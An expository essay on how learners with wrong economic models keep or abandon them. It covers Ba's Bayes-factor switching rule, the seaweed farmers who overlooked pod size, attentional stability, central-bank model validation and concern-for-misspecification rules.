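Ba extends the switching rule to K rivals. In each period, the learner computes a Bayes factor for every rival against her current model. If the largest factor exceeds α, she switches to that rival. Ba constructs a case in which a learner who starts with the true model is certain to abandon it.

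The case is like rolling a fair die with K faces. In each period, the learner rolls it by hand for free or pays a small fee to roll it from a cup. The die is fair either way, and she loses K whenever it shows a 1. She knows this at the start, so she rolls by hand. Each face has one rival model. Every rival predicts that the die is fair when rolled from the cup, but that a roll by hand will almost always show that rival's face. The rivals also give a 1 a slightly higher chance by hand than from the cup.

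Suppose the threshold is 20 and K is 22. Each rival, apart from the one for face 1, can assign a probability of 93.4 per cent to its own face, 4.6 per cent to face 1 and 0.1 per cent to every other face. The rival for face 1 assigns 97.9 per cent to that face. The true model assigns 1/22, or 4.5 per cent, to every face. Whichever face comes up first, the rival for that face has a Bayes factor of at least 20.5, so the learner switches to it.

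Under her new model, the cup reduces her expected loss by at least 0.022 per roll. If the fee is 0.01, she pays it every time. All the models make the same predictions for rolls from the cup, so the Bayes factors never change again, and she never returns to the true model. The fee here is small, but with 100 faces and 100 rivals she could pay nearly 0.8 per roll for no benefit, when her average loss from the die is only 1 per roll.

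The construction works whenever K is greater than α + 1, because the Bayes factor in favour of the lucky rival must exceed α, and after one roll it can be arbitrarily close to K − 1.

By Ville's inequality, each rival has a chance of at most 1/α of ever making the learner leave the true model, so K rivals together have a chance of at most K/α. With a threshold of α = 20, five rivals have at most a 25 per cent chance. For 22 rivals the limit is above 100 per cent, so it gives no protection. Adding the chances usually overstates the danger, because several rivals may do well on the same data. But here only one rival can be lucky on the first roll, so adding their chances of 1/22 gives the exact probability, which is 1.

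Raising the threshold α above the number of rivals, K, solves the problem. Ba proves that her main theorem then holds again, so a model can survive against any K rivals, at some prior, exactly when it has a p-absorbing self-confirming equilibrium. At a threshold of 20, the theorem covers up to 19 rivals and the die example applies only from 22 rivals up, so the cases of 20 and 21 rivals remain undecided.

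Within a restricted family, the threshold α may have to be much higher. Ba's condition there is that α exceeds K raised to the power 1/d, where K is the number of rivals and d is the power in the definition of local dominance. For the investor who underestimates the variance, d is ¼, so five rivals would require a threshold above 5⁴ = 625.

Somebody who wants to mislead the learner could exploit this. Ba compares her result with one by Schwartzstein and Sunderam, in which a persuader sees the data and then proposes a model that fits them. In Ba's example, the persuader can propose models before there are any data, as long as he proposes enough of them.

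The learner would also be safe if she treated the 22 rivals as one model with 22 equally weighted parameter values. After the first roll, the Bayes factor in favour of this combined model would be about 1.95 if the die showed a 1, and about 0.95 if it showed any other face. The lucky value would count for only 1/22 of the total. She goes wrong because she gives each rival a fresh start with its full weight, then looks only at the best.

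### Scoring a model by its best or worst parameter value

A learner makes the same mistake within a single rival if she scores each model by its best-fitting parameter value, as in a standard likelihood-ratio test. The combined model for the die would again score at least 20.5. If a rival includes all of her model's parameter values and others, it never scores lower than her model, so once she switches to it, she never returns.

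Ba proves that under this rule, every model has some threshold below which it can't be globally robust. No threshold makes a model globally robust if outcomes vary continuously, if the model has no p-absorbing self-confirming equilibrium, or if rivals can contain any number of parameter values.

A coin example shows why it matters how many values a rival model allows. Suppose the learner correctly models a coin as fair, and the rival allows any probability of heads. After 63 heads in 100 flips, the rival's best value, 0.63, fits the data about 31 times as well as 0.5. With a uniform prior on the rival's values, the Bayes factor would be only about 3.7. At the hundredth flip, the chance of an imbalance at least this large in either direction is only about 1.2 per cent. But if the learner keeps flipping and checking the best value's fit against that of 0.5, this ratio will eventually pass 20,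 or any other threshold, with probability one.

The opposite rule scores each model by its worst-fitting parameter value, so it favours people who have no doubts, whether or not they are right. Under this rule, the worker who only observes had just one globally robust model, the true one. When actions produce the data, a wrong model without traps can also be globally robust, at any threshold, if it has a single parameter value and predicts perfectly in the long run. One example is the model of an overconfident artist who is certain that his talent is 2 and that demand is 1. He makes no effort, and his sales are exactly what he expects. His model would fail if he also considered a demand of 1.33. Both of the news reader's models, the correct one with three states and the wrong one with two, would also fail under this rule.

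### Switching at the slightest advantage

Ba's main theorem requires the Bayes factor threshold for switching models to be above 1, but any value above 1 will do. If the threshold is exactly 1, the learner switches whenever the Bayes factor favors a rival at all, and many more models fail to survive.

The worker in the earlier example gives even odds to good luck, with a success rate of 0.5, and bad luck, with a rate of 0.3. Suppose she compares her model with one that differs only in giving good luck a prior of 50.1 per cent. As she learns that her luck is good, the Bayes factor tends to 0.501/0.5, or 1.002. She would never switch if the threshold were 1.01. With a threshold of 1, she moves to the rival permanently, although both models contain the truth and end up making the same predictions.

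A model without traps survives at this threshold only if each of its parameter values supports a p-absorbing self-confirming equilibrium. Ba shows that this holds even when the learner considers only neighbouring models, so local and global robustness coincide. The news reader's correct model therefore fails even if she is almost certain of the neutral state from the start. But her wrong model passes in the version where she trusts the neutral outlet.

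## Seaweed farmers who overlooked what their own plots could teach them

Every learner so far has used all the data available to her, even the investor who never questioned her variance. In practice, people ignore much of what they could observe. Seaweed farmers in Nusa Penida, an Indonesian district where people have farmed seaweed since the early 1980s, had 18 years of experience on average, but most could not say how big the pieces they planted were.

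Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, surveyed 489 seaweed farmers. These farmers cut seaweed from their last harvest into pieces called pods, tie the pods at intervals along lines, and stretch the lines between stakes in shallow water. They harvest after 35 to 40 days and start again. Nearly all could state the distance between their lines, and nearly all had an opinion about the best distance between pods. But 86 per cent could not state the size of their pods, and 87 per cent would not even guess which size was best.

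Their plots showed the same difference. The distance between pods averaged 15 centimetres, with a standard deviation across farmers of about 10 per cent of the mean. Pod size averaged 106 grams, with a standard deviation of 27 per cent. Sizes also varied within a single farmer's plot, typically by 39 grams between small and large pods. Every few weeks, this variation gave the farmer rough evidence about the effect of pod size, but he never examined it.

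### The trials

Hanna and colleagues randomly chose 117 farmers and varied the pods on about ten lines in one plot per farmer. In a sorting trial, 65 farmers cut their pods as usual. Fieldworkers then sorted the pods into small, medium and large, and hung each group on its own lines. In a weight trial, the other 52 farmers planted pods of fixed weights, which could fall outside the farmers' usual range. This trial also compared pods spaced 15 and 20 centimetres apart. The farmers watched or helped throughout, so they had access to all the measurements.

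| Change in pod size | Estimated income gain, median farmer | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| From his average size to the best of his own three groups | 7% | 3–14% |
| From the worst of his own three groups to the best | 23% | 19–28% |
| From his average size to the best fixed weight | 38% | 24–59% |

The farmers did pay attention to spacing, and they had little to gain by changing it. For 80 per cent of those in the weight trial, 15 centimetres was the better distance, and most already used it.

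The income gains are projections from a single harvest and assume that prices would hold if everyone grew more. Hanna and colleagues did not measure later incomes. Choosing the best of several noisy averages also overstates the gain somewhat. In the sorting trial, pods of the same size hung together on three or four lines, so part of the difference could come from where those lines were. The weight trial avoided this by placing the sizes at random.

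The gap between 7 and 38 per cent suggests that many farmers' best size lay outside the range they used. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that too little experimentation may therefore have contributed to the problem, as it does for Ba's artist. But inattention has to explain why the farmers missed the gains within their own range.

### What changed the farmers' behaviour

Fieldworkers later visited the participants and a control group, 232 farmers in all. The first visit came after the trials but before anyone had explained the results. At that point, taking part had made no detectable difference to pod size. Participants' pods had become about 2 grams smaller relative to the control group's, well within the margin of error.

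The fieldworkers then gave each participant a table of the returns on his own plot, broken down by pod size, and told him which size had done best. About two months later, the share of farmers who reported changing their methods had risen by 16 percentage points relative to the control group, where 11 per cent reported a change. Spacing did not change, but participants' pods were now about 7 grams larger, relative to the control group, than before the trials. That estimate is only marginally significant, and it loses significance when the analysis allows for fixed differences between farmers. The evidence is stronger for the difference in growth between the two visits, when participants' pods grew by nearly 7 grams while the control group's shrank by about 2 (p = 0.003).

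The clear effect on pod size came from the sorting trial, even though its projected gains were smaller. In the weight trial, the fieldworkers advised only about 55 per cent of farmers to plant larger pods, so increases and decreases in pod size may have cancelled out in the average.

The farmers had already seen all the data in the table, which supports the view that they had failed to notice a pattern. Hanna and colleagues argue against the explanation that the farmers couldn't do the arithmetic, saying they had managed it for spacing. The differences in size were also easy to see or feel. Still, the table drew attention to pod size, presented the calculated results, and came with a personal recommendation. No group received only a hint that size matters, so the study can't separate these effects. The participants also knew that a summary was coming, which gave them less reason to work out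 the results themselves.

There seems to be no direct replication. In the closest later test, *The Complexity of Multidimensional Learning in Agriculture*, Laajaj and Macours (2025) randomly invited farmers in Kenya to take part in trials of different input combinations over three seasons. Adoption rose steadily afterwards, even though it did not raise profits for several seasons, and know-how rose fastest among highly skilled farmers, who experimented most. This suggests that taking part in a trial can change behaviour. But these farmers had several seasons to decide whether to adopt inputs, while the seaweed farmers had a single harvest to notice something they had overlooked for years.

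### Attentional stability

In *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023) use this kind of inattention to explain how a wrong model can last. They assume that the learner's actions do not affect what she can observe, and that she can look up any past data she thinks useful. Her only limitation is that she ignores any data her model implies is useless.

1. Take the learner's model and the decisions she has to make.
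2. Find a way of filtering the data that, according to her model, costs her nothing. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues call this a sufficient attentional strategy. It is minimal if she could not ignore anything more without expecting to do worse.
3. Compute the Bayes factor in favour of the true model, using only the data that pass through the filter.
4. If the Bayes factor stays bounded with probability one, however long she continues, her model is attentionally stable under that strategy. If there is a positive probability that it grows without bound, the model is attentionally unstable.

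This test has no switching threshold, so a Bayes factor that levels off at 50 counts as stable, even though a learner with a threshold of 20 would change models. The test is stricter than Ba's definition in another respect, since Ba requires only a positive probability that the learner keeps her model.

The learner doesn't need to have the true model in mind. The test is whether the data she noticed for other reasons would make the true model look overwhelmingly better if she thought of it. In many cases she needs to notice only which action is best today, so she has no reason to register even an event that is impossible under her model.

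### A farmer who records only his total

Suppose a farmer plants ten lines in each cycle, and each line yields a good or a poor harvest. Lines with large pods do well 60 per cent of the time, and lines with small pods 40 per cent. He ignores pod size, so each line is equally likely to get large or small pods. According to his model, every line does well half the time, whatever its pod size. He records only how many lines did well, because he thinks that is all he needs to decide whether seaweed pays better than fishing.

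In one cycle, six lines do well. His model gives this total a probability of 210/1,024, or about 20.5 per cent, and so does the true model, because a line whose pod size is unknown does well half the time under that model too. The likelihood ratio is 1 for every possible total, so his records can never provide evidence against his model.

Now add the sizes. Suppose that four of five lines with large pods did well, and two of five with small pods. Each good line with large pods and each poor line with small pods multiplies the Bayes factor in favour of the truth by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. There are seven of these. Each of the other three lines multiplies it by 0.8. The result for the cycle is

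1.2⁷ × 0.8³ ≈ 1.83.

On average, the logarithm of the full-data Bayes factor rises by about 0.020 per line, or 0.20 per cycle. The Bayes factor itself reaches 20 after about 15 cycles, or a year and a half. After 150 cycles, or about 15 years, it is typically around 13 trillion, while the Bayes factor on the farmer's own records is still 1. If he planted only large pods, he would get six good lines per cycle instead of five, a 20 per cent gain.

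His model is safe because it predicts the totals correctly. It would still be attentionally stable if he had to learn the overall success rate from a short list of rates that included the correct one. But if he were certain that 60 per cent of all lines do well, and still had a reason to count them, the totals alone would bring the Bayes factor to 20 in about 15 cycles.

### Which errors last

Models that ignore an important distinction tend to last longer than models that include an irrelevant one. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues use pod size as an example of an important distinction that farmers ignore. As an example of an irrelevant one, a farmer might be sure that the phase of the moon affects his harvest but unsure how much. If the size of the effect determines when he should plant, he will record his harvests by phase, find no difference, and have strong evidence against his model.

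The same applies to outcomes. Suppose a patient recovers quickly from half her colds, with or without medicine, but believes that she never recovers quickly without it. She sees nothing to learn from untreated colds, so she tracks only the treated ones and credits the medicine with every quick recovery. A man who believes that an oil sometimes makes people ten years younger makes the opposite mistake of expecting something that never happens. If he needs to know how often the oil works, he will keep count and find that it never does.

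A learner who is unsure can discover an error that she would have missed if she had been certain. Suppose the patient thinks her chance of a quick recovery without medicine is either 1/8 or 1/4. She is closer to the truth than when she thought it was zero, but now she may have a reason to count her untreated colds. The value 1/4 loses 0.144 in log-likelihood per cold, so the Bayes factor reaches 20 after about 20 colds. Ba's pessimistic worker, by contrast, had no decision to make and thought she knew her success rate, so with this kind of attention she would never have counted her successes and would have kept her wrong model.

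Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues prove that when conditions are the same in every period, the protected errors last whatever the learner's goal. The other errors fail under some goals but can survive under different ones. In *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018), Kevin He applies the test to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a high draw makes a low one more likely next. People who believe this see no need to record what follows high draws separately from what follows low ones, though those records would test the belief.

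How much a learner loses from an error does not determine whether the error lasts. For any wrong model of this kind, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues can construct a decision problem in which the error is attentionally stable and the loss is arbitrarily large. The learner decides what to notice based on what she expects to gain, and she may expect to gain nothing from the data that would help her most.

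Better records do not necessarily help either. Suppose a manager thinks an employee succeeds at either 40 or 60 per cent of jobs, when the true figure is 80. The manager gives the employee important work whenever the higher figure seems more likely. If the firm keeps complete records, the manager can simply check each day whether the employee has succeeded more often than not, and never learn by how much. Without those records, the manager has to keep a running tally, and the Bayes factor in favour of the true figure reaches 20 after about 33 jobs.

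Knowing less can also help people notice a mistake. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues describe a bagel seller who correctly believes that demand is weak but wrongly concludes that a low price is best. He has no reason to study what would happen at a higher price. A consultant who shares his mistake about prices, but doesn't know whether demand is weak or strong, has to examine the sales figures to find out. She may discover that the figures fit neither possibility. This is one explanation for why outsiders catch mistakes that better-informed people miss.

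### Ignoring the data or never producing them

Ba's overconfident artist makes no effort, so he gets no ongoing data on what effort would bring. But the seaweed farmer plants pods of every size he needs to compare. His model is wrong about the yield of both large and small pods, so he isn't in a self-confirming equilibrium. If he compared models on all his data, as Ba assumes, his model would not even be locally robust. A rival model with success rates of 51 per cent for large pods and 49 per cent for small pods would reach a Bayes factor of 20 after about 79 cycles, or eight years.

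The artist and the farmer also need different remedies. A patron who made the artist work harder would expose his error. The farmer already varies his pods, so making him do so would achieve nothing, but a table of past results would help him. Such a table would not help an artist who had never made any effort, since every entry would be consistent with his model.

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues make the strong assumption that the learner gives the truth a probability of exactly zero. They acknowledge that if she gave it even a tiny probability, she would eventually notice her error, because attention takes almost no effort in their theory. They defend the assumption as a fair description of someone who has entirely neglected a possibility. People do miss surprisingly obvious things when looking for something else. In one experiment they cite, many experienced radiologists searching lung scans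 for nodules failed to notice an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule.

Hanna and colleagues' own theory does not need this assumption. Their farmer thinks that pod size might matter, but paying attention to it takes effort. Suppose tracking pod size would cost him the equivalent of one day's income, and he would gain 20 days' income if size turned out to matter. If he thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of this, he expects to gain only 0.4 days' income, so he doesn't bother, and he never sees the evidence that would change his mind. Hanna and colleagues compare him to the doctors who dismissed hand-washing long after others had suggested that it might save lives. Mentioning pod size to him would not be enough unless it convinced him that the chance of its mattering was above 5 per cent.

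## A central bank that tests its model against the data alone

A learner who judges her model only against rivals can't find fault with it until she has thought of a rival. Central banks often rely instead on one main model, watch how well it fits the data, and look for another after it fails. Cho and Kasa built a theory of this practice in *Learning and Model Validation* (2015), drawing on Christopher Sims's account of his visits to the world's major central banks.

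The central bank has a list of models and suspects that all of them are wrong. In each period it runs a statistical test on the model in use. If the model passes, the bank updates the coefficients and sets policy as if it would keep the model forever. If the model fails, the bank draws another at random from the list, perhaps favoring models that have forecast well. It may draw the rejected model again.

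### Sargent's Phillips curve

Cho and Kasa apply the theory to an economy from Thomas Sargent's work on postwar American inflation. The central bank tries to minimise the sum of the squares of inflation and unemployment. Its first model is a Phillips curve, a straight line along which higher inflation goes with lower unemployment.

In fact, unemployment averages 5 per cent whatever inflation target the bank chooses, because the public anticipates the target. Only surprise inflation lowers unemployment, by one point for each point of surprise, and the surprises are random.

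They still leave a correlation in the data. If the target is 5 per cent, unemployment averages 4 per cent when inflation happens to be 6, and 6 per cent when inflation happens to be 4. The bank therefore estimates that unemployment equals 10 minus inflation. By this estimate, zero inflation would mean 10 per cent unemployment and a loss of 100. The bank concludes that a target of 5 is best, with a loss of 25 + 25 = 50. The estimated line exactly fits the data the bank sees at that target, so this is a self-confirming equilibrium. Zero inflation would in fact leave unemployment at 5 per cent and halve the loss to 25.

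The bank's other model is a vertical Phillips curve, in which unemployment does not depend on inflation. It implies an inflation target of zero, which is the right policy. But the model is also wrong, because it leaves out the effect of surprises.

A comparison of fit would lead the bank to the worse policy. If the two kinds of shock in this economy are equally variable, ignoring the surprises doubles the variance of the errors in predicting unemployment. At a fixed target, this lowers the vertical curve's log-likelihood by about 0.35 per period relative to the sloping curve's, so the Bayes factor in favour of the sloping curve reaches 20 in about nine periods. In a simulation by Cho and Kasa, a bank that averages the two models by Bayes' rule ends up convinced of the sloping one. A bank that has only the sloping curve and tests whether its slope is zero does little better, because the correlation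 is real and the bank soon finds it.

### How rare runs of data choose the model

Cho and Kasa's own test checks for a pattern in the model's errors. If the model fits, the corrections to its coefficients from new data are random and tend to cancel out. If the corrections keep pointing the same way, the test statistic grows, and above some threshold the bank rejects the model. The bank can compute the statistic without specifying a rival model. The threshold is high just after a switch, so that the new model's coefficients have time to adjust to the data that its own policy produces.

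Cho and Kasa assume that every model on the list can adapt in this way. A rejection is therefore a false alarm, caused by an unusual run of shocks that pushes the estimates away from equilibrium. False alarms keep happening because the bank discounts old data. Each period, it moves its estimates a small fixed fraction of the way, called the gain, towards what the latest observation suggests. With a gain of 0.01, its memory is roughly a hundred periods long, so the estimates never settle completely.

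The sloping curve is fragile because the bank's response amplifies such a run. Suppose chance reduces the estimated slope from 1 to 0.9, while the line still passes through 5 per cent inflation and 5 per cent unemployment. The bank lowers its target to 4.7 and expects unemployment to rise to 5.25. Unemployment stays at 5, which makes the line look even flatter, so the bank lowers its target again. Inflation soon falls to about zero. In Sargent's version, the bank never considers another model, so it gradually rediscovers the correlation and inflation climbs back to 5 per cent. In Cho and Kasa's version, the sudden change in the estimates makes the sloping curve fail the test, and the bank can move to the vertical one.

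Under the vertical curve, by contrast, the bank sets a target of zero whatever it thinks average unemployment is, so a mistaken estimate doesn't affect the data, and the data correct it. The bank rejects the model only if chance moves that estimate about four standard errors from the truth. In Cho and Kasa's approximation, the average wait for such an error is the length of the bank's memory, a hundred periods, multiplied by exp(8), where 8 is half of four squared. Since exp(8) is about 3,000, the average wait is about 300,000 periods, compared with 105 for the sloping curve. If a period is a month, the sloping curve lasts about nine years on average and the vertical one about 25,000 years.

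A model lasts about exp(V/ε)/ε periods on average, where ε is the gain and V is the model's rate function, which measures how improbable the most likely route to a rejection is. As the gain shrinks, the bank almost always uses the model with the largest V. If one model has a V of 0.03 and another has a V of 0.02, the first lasts 2.7 times as long as the second with a gain of 0.01, and 22,000 times as long with a gain of 0.001. The odds of drawing each model after a rejection hardly matter, because they only multiply these ratios by a constant.

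These formulas are approximations for small gains. In Cho and Kasa's simulations, the sloping curve fails less often than once in 105 periods. They acknowledge that a gain of 0.01 may be too large for the approximation to be accurate. The two figures are so far apart that this error would not change the ranking.

### When the worse model lasts longer

A model has a large rate function if its errors have little effect on policy, its forecasts contain little noise, and the data determine its coefficients precisely. A false model can have all these properties even when the true model lacks them.

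In Cho and Kasa's example, the bank chooses between two sloping curves. The Classical version explains unemployment by inflation, as above, and the Keynesian version explains inflation by unemployment. When the two kinds of shock are equally variable, the estimated slope of the Keynesian curve is one half. The bank takes this to mean that cutting inflation by one point would raise unemployment by two points. It therefore settles on an inflation target of 10 per cent, which produces a loss of 125, compared with 50 under the Classical curve.

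The Keynesian curve nevertheless dominates. Unemployment varies twice as much as inflation around its average, so the bank estimates the Keynesian slope more precisely, and chance seldom moves it far. The Classical curve fails more often, although its failures would help the bank by bringing inflation down. A test based on losses would reverse the ranking. Cho and Kasa use statistical fit because the staff who build a bank's models often don't know exactly what its policymakers want. Cho and Kasa conjecture that the vertical curve would dominate again if the bank added it to its list of models, so the outcome depends heavily on which models are on the list.

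### News that is too improbable

A bank that tests its model looks at errors over many periods, whereas the agent in Ortoleva (2012), *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, can abandon her beliefs after a single piece of news. She has several priors, which can be thought of as different economic models, and a belief about which of them is right. She starts with the prior she considers most likely. When news arrives, she follows this rule.

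1. If her current prior gave the news a probability above a threshold ε, she keeps the prior and updates it by Bayes' rule.
2. Otherwise, she goes back to her original belief about the priors, updates that belief in light of the news, and adopts whichever prior now has the most weight. She then updates this prior by Bayes' rule too.

The rule also covers news she had thought impossible, where Bayes' rule is undefined. Ortoleva motivates his rule with evidence that people overreact to dramatic events and with the example of an investor who questions her economic model after a financial crisis.

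Suppose the investor's model gave the crisis a probability of 1 per cent, and the only alternative gave it 2 per cent. She initially thought her model 60 per cent likely to be right and the alternative 40 per cent. She reconsiders after the crisis because 1 per cent is below ε, which is 5 per cent. The new weights are proportional to 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 and 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008, so the alternative now has 57 per cent and she adopts it. The crisis was nearly as improbable under the rival, so the Bayes factor is only 2, and Ba's switcher, with a threshold of 20, would keep her model.

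Ortoleva's agent reviews her choice of model after an improbable event, but she may still keep it. If she had initially given her model a probability of 70 per cent, it would have scored higher than its rival, 0.007 to 0.006.

The two rules can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose ε is 1 per cent, and the news has a probability of 4 per cent under the investor's model and 90 per cent under the alternative. The Bayes factor is 22.5, so Ba's switcher changes models. Ortoleva's agent doesn't consider changing, because 4 per cent is above her threshold.

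An absolute threshold suits a single piece of news better than a long record, because any particular long record is improbable. Each exact sequence of five flips of a fair coin has a probability of 1/32, or about 3 per cent. With ε at 5 per cent, an agent who knew that the coin was fair and recorded every flip would start reconsidering after the fifth, whatever she saw. From then on she would always use the prior with the most weight, so she would be comparing models with no reluctance to switch. Cho and Kasa describe Ortoleva's framework as essentially static and note that it leaves out the effect of the agent's choices on her data.

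### Trusting the model less instead of replacing it

Cho and Kasa's bank trusts its current model completely until the day it rejects it. Lanzani points out that the same is true of Ba's switcher. The agent in Lanzani (2025), *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, never replaces her model, but acts more cautiously when it explains the past badly. (Lanzani says that she has many models. In the terms used here, these are the parameter values of a single model.)

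For each parameter value, she asks how badly an action might turn out if the true distribution of outcomes, p, differed from the predicted one. She values the action at the lowest figure that any p gives for

expected payoff under p + (1/λ) × KL divergence of the prediction from p.

She then averages these values over the parameters, using her current beliefs. The number λ measures her concern for misspecification. When λ is near zero, the second term rules out every p except the prediction, and she maximises her expected payoff. When it is very large, she looks only at the worst possible outcome.

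The data determine her concern, λ. After t periods, she calculates how much lower the log-likelihood of her best-fitting parameter value is than that of the best-fitting distribution in a much broader set, which can include every possible distribution if there are finitely many outcomes. She divides this difference by t and by a constant c to get λ. In the long run, λ is therefore the KL divergence of her best parameter value, averaged over the actions she takes, divided by c.

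Lanzani illustrates the benefit with a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out, and a bet wins or loses 1. She thinks the probability of heads is 0.9 or 0.4. The value 0.4 fits better, so a single-model learner ends up betting on tails and loses 0.2 per flip on average. Lanzani's agent notices that 0.4 fits worse than the observed frequency of heads, by 0.081 in log-likelihood per flip. With c at 0.1, her concern settles at 0.81. She then values the bet on tails at −0.19 and stays out. Staying out saves her 0.2 per flip, but she never discovers that betting on heads would earn her 0.2.

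### Lenient and demanding agents

Dividing the total loss by t keeps the agent's concern in proportion to her average error. A lenient agent divides by something that grows faster, such as t². She attributes too much of the misfit to chance, so her concern fades even if her model is badly wrong. Lanzani proves that if she settles on an action, it is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, as it would be for a learner who never worries. In the coin example, she bets on tails.

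A demanding agent might divide by √t. Her concern then grows without limit as long as her model makes any error. If she settles on an action, it is the one with the best worst case. Lanzani compares her to people who believe in the "law of small numbers" and expect even short records to match the true probabilities closely.

Suppose the demanding agent's model assigns heads a probability of 0.55. This is close enough to the truth that she rightly bets on heads, earning 0.2 per flip. But her model loses 0.005 in fit per flip, and after about 1,500 flips her concern has typically grown enough that she stops betting for good. If she divided by t instead, with c at 0.1, her concern would settle at 0.05 and she would keep betting.

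Lanzani uses two requirements to single out the rule that divides by t. The agent should earn nearly as much as she could guarantee herself in the worst case, and if her model is nearly correct, she should earn nearly as much as the best action would. The rule meets both requirements for a suitable c, provided the same parameter value fits best whichever action she takes. In some decision problems, no rule that is always more lenient or always more demanding meets both. But the right c varies from problem to problem, so the agent has to know something about her situation to choose it.

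Caution can also make a bias worse. In another of Lanzani's examples, a buyer overlooks that sellers who ask higher prices have better goods, so she bids too little. Because her model fits the data poorly, she becomes warier of trading, which can lower her bid further. And a model that is exactly right about the results of the agent's current action causes no concern, so Lanzani's agent could remain in the overconfident artist's equilibrium forever.

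### Why caution comes and goes

The agent's concern depends on what she does, so she may never settle on one action. *Complexity and Misspecification* (Fudenberg and Mudekereza, 2026) describes a central bank that chooses between pegging its currency and letting it float. The paper's numerical example of a safe and a risky action can represent this choice. The peg is worth 7/12, or about 0.583, whatever happens. The float is worth 1 if it goes well and 0 if it goes badly, and the bank's model puts the probability that it goes well at 70 per cent.

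Suppose the float really goes well half the time, the model is right about the peg, and c is 0.05. A bank with no concern floats, because 0.7 is more than 0.583. But the model loses 0.087 in log-likelihood per period under the float, and if the bank floated forever, its concern would approach 1.74. Once its concern passes about 1.01, the peg looks better. The model loses no log-likelihood under the peg, so the average loss falls and the bank returns to the float. In the long run, it floats in about 58 per cent of periods.

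Lanzani proves that if the frequencies of the actions settle down, they settle at a mixed equilibrium like this one, where they produce exactly the concern that makes the agent indifferent, so she has little to gain by breaking the cycle. He applies the result to a bank that doesn't realise that aggressive monetary policy makes inflation more variable. If c is small enough, neither an aggressive nor a conservative policy can last. This gives a different explanation of the policy cycles Sargent described, because the bank's trust in its model rises and falls even if its estimates do not.

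Good surprises raise the agent's concern just as bad ones do. If the float actually went well 90 per cent of the time, the model would lose 0.116 per period under the float, and the bank would float in only about 43 per cent of periods. It would float less often than before, even though the float would now be worth 0.9 and the peg still only 0.583.

### A preference for simple fears

Fudenberg and Mudekereza show that a preference for simplicity can end such cycles. They penalise complexity in the scenarios the agent fears, not in the models she considers, by adding a weight μ times the entropy of p to the expression that Lanzani's agent minimises. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, from zero when one outcome is certain to its maximum when all outcomes are equally likely. The agent therefore gives more attention to fears that concentrate on a few outcomes.

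The bank may fear that the float will go badly, but no such fear can make the peg look worse, because the peg's payoff is always the same. The penalty therefore favours the peg. At a concern of 1, the bank values the float at 0.584 and the peg at 0.583, so it narrowly prefers to float. When μ is 0.4, the chance of success in the bank's feared scenario falls from 46 to 44 per cent, and the bank narrowly prefers the peg.

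In their March 2026 version, Fudenberg and Mudekereza prove that a strong enough preference for simplicity makes the agent choose the safe action in the long run. Their main condition is that whenever the risky action looks at least as good as the safe one, the feared scenario for the safe action is more spread out than the one for the risky action by at least some fixed amount. The abstract of the June revision says more cautiously that complexity aversion "can eliminate" the cycles.

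The bank in the example above would keep cycling. Fudenberg and Mudekereza make μ proportional to the agent's concern, so that a learner with a correct model ends up maximising her expected payoff. The bank's model is exactly right about the peg, so if it pegged its currency permanently, its concern would fade, μ would fall with it, and the float would look better again. The cycle can end at the peg only if the peg also produces data that the model doesn't explain.

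Fudenberg and Mudekereza find that ending a cycle raises long-run payoffs in settings where the safe action is better, but it is not always an improvement. If the float went well 90 per cent of the time, a bank that stopped cycling and kept the peg would give up the better policy altogether.

### What a test finds and what a comparison finds

Testing her model against the data alone would have helped the investor who assumed that a stock's returns had a variance of 1 when it was really 4. She kept her model because all the rivals she considered made the same assumption. Her model implies that 5 per cent of returns should fall outside a certain range, but about 33 per cent do, so in a sample of twenty she would expect one and typically find six or seven. She could see from this that something was wrong with her model, even if she had no idea what to replace it with.

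But she would have to check more than whether her errors averaged zero, because her model would pass that test. Cho and Kasa note that their own test is equivalent to comparing the model with slightly different versions of itself, so it too involves rivals of a kind, although the bank never specifies them.

Comparing a model with a rival is better at finding small, persistent errors than testing it against the data alone. Suppose a worker believes that her success rate is 0.45 when it is 0.5. If she remembers only the last hundred attempts, as the bank roughly does, the error is about one standard error. A test that rejects at four standard errors will rarely detect it, and further attempts don't help because she forgets the old ones. If she kept all her data and compared her model with the true one, the Bayes factor would reach 20 after about 600 attempts.

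Comparing models also protects a true model better than testing it against the data alone. With a threshold of 20, Ba's switcher has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever leaving the true model for a given rival. A bank with a short memory and a fixed test threshold will eventually reject any model, including the true one. Each time the bank returns to the true model, it will eventually reject it again.

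Neither method can detect an error in a model that exactly predicts the results of the learner's current actions. At 5 per cent inflation, the sloping Phillips curve passes the test and also fits at least as well as any rival. The bank moves away from 5 per cent only because it gives recent data more weight, which lets chance events change its estimates and therefore its policy. If it weighted all past data equally, its estimates would settle down over time, and it would become less likely to discover that it could lower inflation without raising unemployment.

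## A trader who averages two models instead of choosing one

Ba's switcher and the central bank in Cho and Kasa each act on one model at a time. On the standard account of rationality, a learner who takes two models seriously should instead give each a probability, revise the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and act on the weighted average of the two predictions. She would never have to switch, because the weight would gradually move to whichever model predicted better.

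Averaging has a good record in forecasting. Le and Clarke (2022) compared six methods of averaging predictions, including Bayesian averaging and random forests, with the components each method combines. For regression problems, they found conditions under which the average eventually predicts at least as well as any component. But the learners here often change the data they learn from, which fitting a regression does not usually do.

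### Can people put probabilities on models?

Ba answers the objection with an argument from the statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian decision theory. Savage thought the theory applied only to "modest little worlds", meaning limited problems. He called it "utterly ridiculous" to expect a person to consider every possible policy for the rest of her life and choose one now. Ba adds that rival models can rest on conflicting ideas, as earth-centred and sun-centred astronomy do, so people can hardly have precise probabilities for all of them.

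Savage's argument is convincing for all conceivable models but much less so for two. Ba's switcher already has a prior over the parameters of each model and computes the Bayes factor. To average, she needs only one more number, her initial odds between the models. Multiplying these by the Bayes factor gives her current odds, so if she began with even odds, a Bayes factor of 20 means the rival is about 95 per cent likely to be right. Savage's argument is stronger when she thinks of the rival late, because she can't have had a prior for it before then.

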